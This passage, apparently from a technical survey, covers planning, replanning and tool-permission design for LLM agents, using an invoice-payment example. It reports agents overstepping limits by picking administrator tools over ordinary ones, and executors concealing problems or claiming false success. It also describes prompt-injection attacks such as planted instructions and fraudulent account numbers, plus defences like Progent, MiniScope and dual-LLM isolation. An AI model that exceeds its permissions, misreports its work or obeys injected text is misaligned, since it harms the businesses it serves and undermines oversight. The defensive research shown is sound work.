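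Classical planning research has long compared repairing a plan with writing a new one. *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) proved that reusing an old plan is not guaranteed to be more efficient than planning from scratch in the worst case. The problem can be strictly harder if the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible. *Plan Stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) found that, on practical problems, repair could produce a plan faster and stayed closer to the original. These results are compatible because a method with a bad worst case may do well on typical problems.

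Fox and colleagues also argued that stability, meaning keeping a revised plan close to the original, is valuable in itself. For an LLM agent, stability matters more than speed because the agent can write a fresh plan for the invoice in seconds. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in one but not the other. Replacing the database lookup with the contract removes one action and adds another, so the distance is two. A manager who approved the original plan could check that change quickly. A completely new plan might drop the account comparison or repeat a finished step, and the manager would have to read all of it to find out. Stability isn't valuable, however, when the old plan is based on a false belief about who sends the invoices.

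### A payment that may already have gone through

Suppose the executor calls the payment tool and gets no reply within 30 seconds. It gets the same timeout whether the request never reached the bank, the bank's system received it but crashed before acting on it, or the bank scheduled the payment and only the reply was lost.

If the payment did go through, retrying without checking pays the supplier twice. If 40% of payment timeouts happened after the bank had accepted the payment, a company that had ten payment timeouts a month and always retried would make about four duplicate payments. An orchestrator can therefore safely retry the email search after every timeout, but not the payment.

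The usual protection is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the key gives a payment that property. The orchestrator creates the key before the first attempt, saves it and sends it every time:

```
key = "Harlow Paper / invoice 2093"
schedule_payment(amount, date, account, key)  ->  no reply
schedule_payment(amount, date, account, key)  ->  already scheduled, payment 7741
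```

The payment system stores each key with the result of the first request that used it. If a later request uses the same key, the system returns the stored result and schedules nothing new.

When an agent is split, an executor that starts each attempt with an empty context may make up a new idempotency key, so ordinary code should supply the key. A key based on the step's number fails when a new plan numbers the steps differently, so the code can use the supplier's name and invoice number, which stay the same in every plan. Even that key stops working once the payment system deletes it, and it has no effect if the system doesn't support keys.

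In that case the orchestrator should check the state first by looking for a payment against invoice 2093 before trying again. PLANEX did much the same when it checked whether the goal was already true. If the payment is there, the orchestrator doesn't need to retry. If it isn't, the bank may still have accepted the request without listing it yet, so the orchestrator can wait and look again. If it still can't tell whether the payment went through, it should ask a person.

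A state check has to query the bank, because the agent's transcript doesn't reliably show whether a run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge success from transcripts. It classified 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence ranked a failed run above a successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful run could end with the same message as a failed one. A stronger model would probably do better, but it still couldn't determine what the bank's records contain from a transcript that omits them.

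If the duplicate payment has already gone out, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one. Cancelling a scheduled payment before its date fixes the problem completely. Once the money has left, the company has to ask for a refund. The confirmation email can't be unsent, so the agent can only send a correction. It helps to put steps that are hard to undo as late in the plan as possible.

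Compensation needs its own tools and permissions. An executor that can only schedule payments cannot cancel one, so another component or a person must be able to. The cancellation may also time out, so it needs the same precautions as the payment.

### What the planner needs to know

After the timeout, suppose that the executor reports, "I couldn't schedule the payment." A planner that reads only this sentence might reasonably write a new plan to pay from a different bank account, which could pay the supplier twice and get around the first bank's idempotency key. A more useful report would be:

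```
step: schedule payment for invoice 2093
outcome: unknown
error: timeout after 30 seconds
attempts: 1
confirmed effects: none
possible effects: payment scheduled
next check: search the bank's payments for invoice 2093
```

The most important line is the outcome, which needs three possible values: done, not done and unknown. If the form allows only success or failure, the executor has to report a timeout as a failure, and the planner will treat the payment as never made.

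The report should also identify any belief that proved false. A planner told only that no invoice was found may just search again, but if it also learns from the supplier's last email that a billing company now sends the invoices, it has a reason to look somewhere else. Such precise feedback seems to help a great deal with difficult plans. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a benchmark of travel plans with many simultaneous constraints, on which reasoning models alone succeeded about 10% of the time. Adding formal checkers and critics raised the best result to about 65%.

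Splitting an agent can hide problems from the planner. The executor may leave a problem out of its summary, or work around it without saying so and report success. It may also fail to recognise the problem because it never saw the original request. A planner that reads only executors' reports is much like a model diagnosing failures from output-only logs. The planner also needs its own record of earlier attempts, and having one raised success in one of the PEAR pairings.

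Sending back every executor's full history would solve this, but it would also lose the short contexts and protection from untrusted text that motivated the split. A reasonable compromise is for each executor to return a typed report with a link to the raw record, which the orchestrator or a person can open when the report isn't enough.

### Planning and execution in web agents

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested planning and execution separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. To rule out bad planning as a cause of failure, they gave the executor plans based on the steps human experts marked as essential. GPT-5-nano completed every step in 38.5% of these plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. The researchers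 concluded that execution was the main bottleneck.

The executors often failed to adjust to the website's responses. With GPT-5-nano, 34.2% of actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of direct jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In one run, the agent tried to choose a theme park from a menu and failed three times in the same way, clicking the menu before each retry.

The plans also made some difference. GPT-5-nano did worse with its own ordinary-language plans than with the human plans. With plans in PDDL, a formal language that defines each action by what must be true before and after it, the model did nearly as well as with the human plans. The ordinary-language plans averaged 5.5 steps, against 4.4 for the PDDL plans and 3.0 for the human plans, and many of the extra steps assumed details about the website that might be wrong.

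When a step kept failing, the model received the history and chose whether to continue from the last successful step or start over. One round of replanning substantially raised GPT-5-nano's success rate, though Gemini gained very little. But the new plans looked less like the human ones. The share of human steps missing from the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. At least some of this rise occurred because a model that chose to continue was instructed to list only the remaining steps. Aghzal and colleagues also suggest that a model that has explored a website writes plans that the website allows.

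If that is right, some of the failures they count as execution failures were partly planning failures. A sensible human plan can still not fit the page the agent sees. The experiment also gave the replanning agent more attempts, without a comparison group that spent the same effort on plain retries, so the new plan may explain only part of the improvement. The models were small and cheap and read a text version of each page. Their success rates are no guide to the best current agents, though fixing the plan to test the executor would work with any model.

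### A production agent that checks and replans

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates an AI business analyst built by Leni, where Dastidar is founder and chief executive. On GAIA, a planner sent steps to executors, which returned typed results with a value, a citation, a confidence flag and an error class. The planner checked each result before committing to the next step, and it replanned on about 38% of the tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

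The full system answered 75.2% of the 165 questions correctly on a single attempt. A simpler agent using the same kind of model scored about 60%, and adding the planner and executors raised this to about 70%, though both figures are internal estimates. Choosing a suitable model for each step added about four points, and checking and replanning added only about one more. The 38% therefore measures how often the planner changed course, not how often this saved the task. Dastidar acknowledges the limits of testing his own product, and corrects an earlier company figure of 77.6% that had counted the best of several attempts on some questions.

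The most useful numbers come from the company's separate test of its checker on spreadsheets. Another program recalculated each finished spreadsheet, and a small model compared the results with the request. The checker flagged 8 of the 40 spreadsheets with errors and none of the 357 correct ones. The system repaired 6 of the 8 it flagged.

Dastidar combines these rates in a formula. If a step is right with probability p, the checker catches a fraction c of errors and the system fixes a fraction r of those. The checker also flags a fraction f of correct steps, and the attempted fix breaks a fraction b of them. The step's reliability becomes

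p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

In the earlier example of a 50-step task, checking raised success from 36% to 83%. With Leni's rates (c at 20% and r at 75%), checking after every five steps raises it only to 43%. One company's spreadsheet checker may not be typical, but it shows how much the benefit of checking depends on a number that developers rarely measure.

False alarms can make checking harmful. If a step is already right 98% of the time, checking at these rates adds 0.3 percentage points. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of correct steps and half of the attempted fixes did damage, those false alarms would take away 0.49 points.

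It may also matter which model does the checking. The number of repaired spreadsheets fell from 6 to 2 when the model that had written the spreadsheet also checked it, instead of a small, specially trained checker. This was a single run with very small counts, and it can't separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of a separate checker. The result is consistent with Yan's report that Cognition's code reviewer works best without the author's context.

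### How replanning fails

Replanning often fails by producing the same plan again. For example, after the email search finds nothing, the new plan calls for a more careful search, which also finds nothing. Magentic-One's stall counter triggers replanning, but a system also needs a limit on the number of new plans. As a simple safeguard, the orchestrator can reject any new plan that neither uses a new fact nor changes the step that failed.

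A new plan can also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Starting over after step 5 of the invoice task means paying again, unless the new plan begins from a record of what has happened. The web agents could start over with little risk because most of their tasks involved looking things up. If a task involves payments or emails, the new plan should take into account what has already been done.

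Albayaydh and colleagues describe a related "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent accepts a wrong intermediate result deep into a long task and, in most designs, has little ability to notice it and go back. Replanning doesn't help if the new plan rests on the same wrong result. They also report that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, attributes most of the growth in that length to better reliability and error recovery. The bottleneck has therefore eased as models have improved.

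Cost limits how long an agent should keep trying. Suppose 90 of 100 tasks are possible, and each new plan has a 60% chance of completing a possible task. With a limit of three plans per task, the agent writes about 170 plans and misses about six of the possible tasks. With a limit of ten, it completes nearly all of those six but writes about 80 more plans, 70 of them for the ten impossible tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a plan and the value of a finished task. The calculation also assumes that failed attempts do no harm.

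The most serious problem is drift from the goal. Suppose the payment is blocked because the account on the invoice doesn't match the supplier record. A planner told to get the invoice paid might add a step that changes the record to match the invoice. The check would then pass and the payment would go out, possibly to a fraudster. Giving the agent no tool for changing the supplier record would prevent this. Repeating the original request in every replanning prompt wouldn't, because the request was to pay the invoice.

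## Tool scopes: what can be narrowed and how agents behave inside them

A component's tool scope is the set of tools, arguments and data it can use at a given moment. A developer can narrow the invoice agent's scope by giving it no tool for changing supplier records. A narrow scope limits what the agent can do if the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. A shorter list of tools may also help the model choose the right one, but researchers have tested this second benefit much less directly.

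The first reason is the principle of least privilege from computer security, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The programmer of an ordinary program knows its job in advance, but an agent gets a new job with every request, so an action that is necessary for one request can be excessive for another.

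*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. In one example, a user asks for a graph of the past week's work sessions. The skill draws the graph but also sends the report to an outside Telegram account and collects the computer's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it. To test whether an action is necessary, the researchers remove it and check whether the task still succeeds. They found actions that the task didn't permit or didn't need in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%). Their software generated the tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often real users encounter such actions.

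### Forbidding a tool, hiding it and revoking access

Suppose a developer wants to stop the executor that reads attachments from making payments. The weakest measure is an instruction in its prompt, which the model can ignore. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that training makes models better at resisting injected text, but they argue that a model's compliance is only probable and leaves no record of a decision to allow the tool call. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists relying on an agent's own judgment, with no independent check, as a common mistake.

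The developer could instead hide the tool by removing its description from the model's list. This makes a payment less likely, but the bank password may still be in the program that runs the model's tool calls. If the program runs any call whose name it recognises, a model that guesses the name can still pay. An executor with a shell (a tool for running any command on a computer) might also find the password and contact the bank directly. Hiding a tool restricts an agent's authority only if the program refuses calls to tools that aren't on the list and the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

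Revoking access leaves the executor with no working bank credential. The payment tool may still be visible to the model, but calling it will only return an error. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. It usually makes sense to hide the tool as well, so the model doesn't waste calls on it.

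### Five levels of scope

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a developer can narrow a tool's scope. The table applies them to the invoice task. The broad design has one tool with full access to the company's email and bank account, and the narrow design has a separate tool for each operation.

| Level | One broad email-and-bank tool | Narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools are visible | Every component sees a tool that can search, send and delete email, read statements and pay | The payment executor sees only the payment tool |
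| Whether this step may call the tool | Any step can make a payment | The program allows a payment only after the bank accounts match, and only once per invoice |
| Which arguments | Any amount to any account | The amount on the invoice, to the account in the supplier record |
| How much data comes back | Whole email threads and bank statements | The amount, currency, due date, account number and any payment conditions |
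| What a sub-agent inherits | The same email and bank logins | Permission for one payment, which expires after ten minutes |

Giving an executor fewer tools does little good if each tool is still too powerful. A payment executor whose only tool accepts any account number can still send the company's money to a thief, so the most important limit for this executor is on the arguments it can pass to the tool.

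The last level is easy to overlook when splitting an agent. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that has permission only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent that has a valid bank credential, but doesn't mention that the task was read-only. The bank can see who is making the payment, but not that the request came from a stranger's email. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

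### Who decides the scope, and when

The simplest method is to fix each component's scope by its role. An invoice agent gets access to email, supplier records and payments for every task. A person can review these permissions once, and no model can change them. However, the agent can make payments even when someone has only asked it to find an old invoice.

A task-based scope is set from the request, so an agent asked to find an old invoice gets no permission to make payments. A person or system has to work out which permissions each task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models both left out permissions that a task required and granted ones it didn't, and concludes that the models aren't simply too strict or too lenient. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce unnecessary permissions, but it could also make the model leave out more of the necessary ones.

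A system can also grant permissions step by step. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more as needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). The payment executor would get its permission just before step 4 and lose it straight afterwards. This leaves less time for misuse, but each request needs a decision. If a person makes that decision, approval may become a habit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a company whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who approves almost every request could easily miss one that should be refused.

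The methods can be combined, and Noyan proposes a fixed maximum scope for each role, a narrower scope for each task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Maintaining these limits takes work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that short-lived, narrow permissions need extra infrastructure, can complicate workflows, and can make agents less autonomous. These drawbacks may partly explain why only 9 of 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reported controlling which data and tools their agents could use.

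### Progent: rules about arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and says which arguments it may have, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. For the invoice, the rules might begin like this:

```
allow search_email      if sender = "Harlow Paper"
allow look_up_supplier  if name = "Harlow Paper"
allow schedule_payment  if amount <= 5000
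```

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. Another program, a solver, then compares the calls allowed by the old policy P with those allowed by the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

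A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval. Once the lookup returns the supplier's account, for example, the model can restrict payments to that account without asking anyone. If an email later persuades the model to allow a different account, the solver will catch the expansion.

The order of the steps matters, though. Before the lookup, the rules above allow a payment to any account. If the agent reads a fraudulent attachment first, the model might restrict payments to the fraudster's account. The solver would accept this restriction because it can verify only that the scope hasn't grown, not that it is right.

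Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

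The system approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the results don't depend on anyone refusing a bad request. The initial rules alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a model writing sensible rules before it saw any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few decisions to make.

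The researchers also compared Progent with a method that uses a model to identify which tools a task needs and hides the others. Hiding tools stopped fewer attacks and caused more legitimate tasks to fail, because the method could only block a tool entirely or allow it with any arguments.

Progent needs extra model calls to write and update the rules. It also controls only tool calls, so it wouldn't stop an agent from telling the user a false account number. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write.

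### MiniScope: permissions that a user can approve

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that online services already have. OAuth, a common standard, lets an app act on a user's account without seeing the password. Each service divides its operations into OAuth scopes, such as reading email or managing a calendar. MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers every tool call in the agent's plan.

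If xᵥ is 1 when scope v is in the set and 0 when it isn't, MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(v) xᵥ

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a "read" scope allows 20 operations, a "send" scope allows 5 and a "full access" scope allows 79. A plan that searches email and sends a confirmation would get the first two, for a total of 25. Simply taking the smallest scope for each call isn't always best, because one slightly larger scope may cover several calls. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that permits them.

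The user can then refuse the scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and attaches them only to calls that the granted scopes permit.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan requires full access to the mailbox, and the request for that access gives the user a chance to notice and refuse. But if the email had told the agent to send the reply to an attacker, the ordinary "send" permission would have covered it, because MiniScope doesn't check arguments such as the recipient. MiniScope also can't restrict access more finely than the service's scopes allow, and Gmail has 10 scopes for 79 operations.

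MiniScope added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it had to ask for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. MiniScope also identified six existing connections between AI assistants and online services that had more permission than they needed.

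Counting operations is a crude measure of power because it treats reading a calendar and deleting a mailbox as equal. Zhu and colleagues allow for other formulas. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* raises a deeper problem: there may be no single smallest set of permissions. One set might let the invoice agent read every attachment in the company, and another might let it read all of one employee's email. Neither set contains the other, so someone has to decide which is worse.

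### Tools that appear only when authorised

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) let the model see a risky tool only when the task needs it next and a trusted source has authorised it. They describe each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its level of risk and any facts that authorise its use. A payment tool, for instance, could stay hidden until a program has recorded that two bank accounts match, and text in an email can't create that record.

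At each step, the system looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The system chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus the risk multiplied by λ, a weight set by the developer. If λ is 0.5, a single high-risk step scores 3 and four safe steps score 4, so the system chooses the high-risk step. But it hides the tool needed for that step because nobody has authorised it, and the task stops. If λ is 2, the high-risk step scores 9 and the system takes the safe route.

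Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 invented tasks with a library of about 100 tools. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was visible to it.

| What the agent sees at each step | Risky tools visible, on average | Successful injections | Needed tool visible | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 26.0 | 100% | 100% | 29,875 |
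| The ten best keyword matches | 2.7 | 100% | 82% | 3,414 |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 2,464 |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.2 | 25% | 88% | 1,252 |
| The next tool, if authorised (λ = 2) | 0.2 | 0% | 94% | 1,350 |

With λ at 2, the system blocked none of the tasks that needed a risky tool, but with λ at 0.5 it blocked half of them.

The zero in the table follows from the design, since an agent that can call only visible tools can't call a hidden one. Tests with seven real language models gave the same result, with injections succeeding in 25% of trials without the authorisation check and in none with it. The 25% equals the share of tasks in which the shortest route exposed the risky tool. Where possible, the researchers required the models to call a tool at every step, which left them little opportunity to refuse. The check raised token use by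 about 17%.

The protection depends entirely on who can create the authorising facts, and Iyer and Babu acknowledge that it fails if injected text can create them. Some rules in their own benchmark are permissive. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it if the task calls for a deletion. The system also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible, so the payment tool would still need rules like Progent's.

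AgenTRIM also filters tools at every step. Before the agent runs, AgenTRIM works out and verifies what each tool does, according to Surapani and colleagues. Without this check, the filters would rely on descriptions that may be wrong.

### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

An agent still chooses among the tools in its scope. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Each of its 544 invented scenarios has six tools that can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than necessary, such as an administrator's override. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the powerful tools always work. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary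 ones.

In one scenario, the agent had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry. The small model Qwen3-4B instead used an administrator's tool to enrol the student without the usual checks.

Six of the 11 models in the main test made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The errors seem to have caused many of these choices. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios. It tried one ordinary tool before a powerful one in 13 scenarios, and two in 35.

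These results suggest that it is risky for an orchestrator to leave recovery to the model. But the scoring doesn't suit every task, because it rewards an agent for trying a different ordinary tool after an error. In a payment task, that could duplicate the payment.

General safety training didn't stop models from choosing tools with more privileges than they needed. After Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate test, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the weaker of two permitted tools. An instruction to follow least privilege helped, but it helped less once tools had started to fail.

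Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first gave models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised them for using a powerful tool too early. This reduced over-privileged choices to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B and 18.9% for a smaller Qwen model that reasons before answering. Scores on general tests stayed within about 4% of what they were before. But tool errors worked the same way in training and in the test, always clearing on the second try, so the models may do less well when a tool stays broken.

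### Whether it helps to show a tool's power

A simpler approach is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios for each. A label in each tool's description gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. The paper also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, both alone and with the labels. The table shows how often each model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The last two columns show how often it completed the task without using any powerful tool.

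| Model | Too early: no help | Too early: labels | Too early: instruction | Too early: both | Completed safely: no help | Completed safely: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
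| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels clearly reduced early use of powerful tools, but often only postponed it. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B typically tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got an error from each, and then used the powerful tool. The original scoring doesn't count this as over-privileged, even though a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. DeepSeek used a powerful tool at some point in 62.9% of scenarios without labels and 71.3% with them.

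Adding the instruction led to many more safe completions, probably because it told the models to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone did better than the combination, with safe completion rates of 68.9% and 30.0% respectively. Claude's rates were low partly because it was cautious and often tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the work undone.

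The content of the labels mattered: replacing them with typical response times did not significantly improve any model, and DeepSeek's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. On the two smaller Qwen models, most of the benefit remained even when 30% of the label values were random. In practice, the labels would have to come from a trusted source, because an attacker who could edit them could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

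Tool errors explain most of the problem for those two models. When every tool worked on the first attempt, they used a powerful tool in only 6–8% of scenarios. An orchestrator that handles temporary errors in ordinary code, by retrying the same tool where this is safe, would therefore prevent many of these choices from arising.

### Whether fewer tools make an agent more accurate

Narrowing an agent's tool scope should improve its accuracy, because a model with five tools has fewer ways to choose wrongly than a model with five hundred, and less text to read. An agent that connects to ordinary online services can have hundreds of tools. The ten services that Zhu and colleagues studied have between 32 and 247 operations each, and 933 altogether. If each description took 100 tokens, an agent with access to all of them would begin every pass with about 93,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Prompt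 caching would reduce the cost, but the model would still have to choose from the whole list.

There is less evidence that this makes models choose badly. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 260 configurations, the number of tools varied only between benchmarks, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of task difficulty. Iyer and Babu's agent completed every task even with about 100 tools visible, but it was a simple program that a long list couldn't confuse. Their experiment showed a large saving in tokens but didn't test a language model's accuracy.

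One result from Parkinson and colleagues suggests that the text in a tool list can cause mistakes, at least in a small model. After an error, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool that didn't exist in 96 of the 544 scenarios with the original descriptions, 173 when each description included a response time and 296 when each included a privilege label. There were always six tools, so the added text caused the increase.

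Some systems let an agent search for tools as it needs them. The model starts with a search tool and a few others, describes what it needs to do, and receives the descriptions of the best matches. In Iyer and Babu's test, keyword search used about a ninth as many tokens as showing the model every tool, but at 18% of the steps where the agent needed a particular tool, that tool was missing. A search based on meaning would probably miss fewer tools.

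Tool search doesn't by itself narrow an agent's authority. If the agent can find and load any tool in the library, an attacker can use injected text to tell it which one to search for. In Iyer and Babu's test, all the injections succeeded with keyword search, just as they did with every tool visible. A developer who also wants tool search to limit the agent's authority has to restrict which tools the search can return.

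Developers can measure the effect of a shorter tool list on their own work by running fifty past tasks with only the tools those tasks need, then running them again with fifty unrelated tools added. If the success rate doesn't change, a shorter list may still save tokens or improve security, but it won't make the agent more accurate.

### One general tool or many narrow ones

Developers can also shorten the list by replacing many narrow tools with a few general ones. Codex, for example, has a tool for running commands, which can search files, edit them and test a program. A general tool takes little space in the prompt, and models have seen many examples of common commands in training. Such a tool can also combine several operations in one call and handle cases that nobody planned for. If a supplier sends its invoice in an unusual file format, an agent that can run commands might write a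 short program to read it, which an agent with only an attachment reader couldn't do.

But a general tool is much harder to control. A rule for the payment tool only has to check an amount and an account number. A shell command could do almost anything, so a program would have to work out what the command will do before deciding whether to allow it. Developers therefore usually rely on a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and other programs that the command can reach. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox can stop a command from deleting the computer's files, but can't determine whether the user's task justifies sending a particular email.

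Offering both kinds of tool for the same job is also risky. Yang and colleagues found that many agents turn to a more powerful option when an ordinary one fails, and a shell with access to the company's accounts would often be that option.

The choice can differ from step to step. For the invoice, the executor that reads attachments could have a shell in a sandbox with no network connection and no credentials, where a strange command could do little harm. The payment executor needs only one tool, which takes an amount and a date. Code fills in the account number from the supplier record.

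## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

Suppose the invoice attachment contains a sentence telling the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. A single agent reads that sentence along with the amount and the due date, then chooses its next tool call. If it mistakes the sentence for part of its task, it sends the list. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the company asked its agent to read the invoice.

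Prompt injection works because the user's request and untrusted data, such as an attachment, reach the model as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that no known method reliably makes a model follow the instructions in one part of that stream and ignore those in another. He considers a filter that catches 99% of injections inadequate because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

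Newer models resist attacks better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. But the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests. It is safer to assume that a model will sometimes obey the attacker, and to limit what can happen when it does.

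### Planning first and reading afterwards

In a plan-then-execute design, the planner writes every step before any component reads outside data, and ordinary code holds the executors to those steps. ReWOO used this design to save tokens, but it also improves security. If the plan is to search, read, look up, pay and confirm, an instruction injected through the attachment can't add a sixth step that changes the supplier record, because the plan is already fixed. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can't introduce actions outside the plan. Pasting a plan into a ReAct agent's prompt doesn't provide this protection. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends combining a fixed plan with narrow tool scopes, so that the executor has only the tool for its current step.

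The attacker can still change what an approved step does. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The plan fixes the recipient, but a malicious calendar entry can still rewrite the message. Similarly, if the plan for the invoice is to pay whatever account number the agent finds in the attachment, a fraudster who puts his own number there gets the money even though every step runs as planned.

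Such an attack needn't contain an instruction. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) counts planted text as prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute states that the authorised refund is $1,074.99, when the platform's record allows $899.99. The agent still resolves the dispute, but it may pay too much. One defence, which finds and deletes suspicious text, cut the success rate of direct instructions from 15.0% to 2.4%. False statements about the current situation were harder to spot, and their success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

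A stricter rule permanently revokes the tools an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this is enough against injections that make one call on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret, a tool whose reply depends on the call, or an untrusted planner. Under this rule, a component that had read the attachment could not then decide to make a payment. Something else would have to pay, and it would still need an amount and an account number.

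### A second model that reads but cannot act

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model can use the tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes values between them. For the invoice, it would work like this:

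1. The privileged model asks for the attachment. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the account number in `$VAR1`. The controller sends the attachment to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
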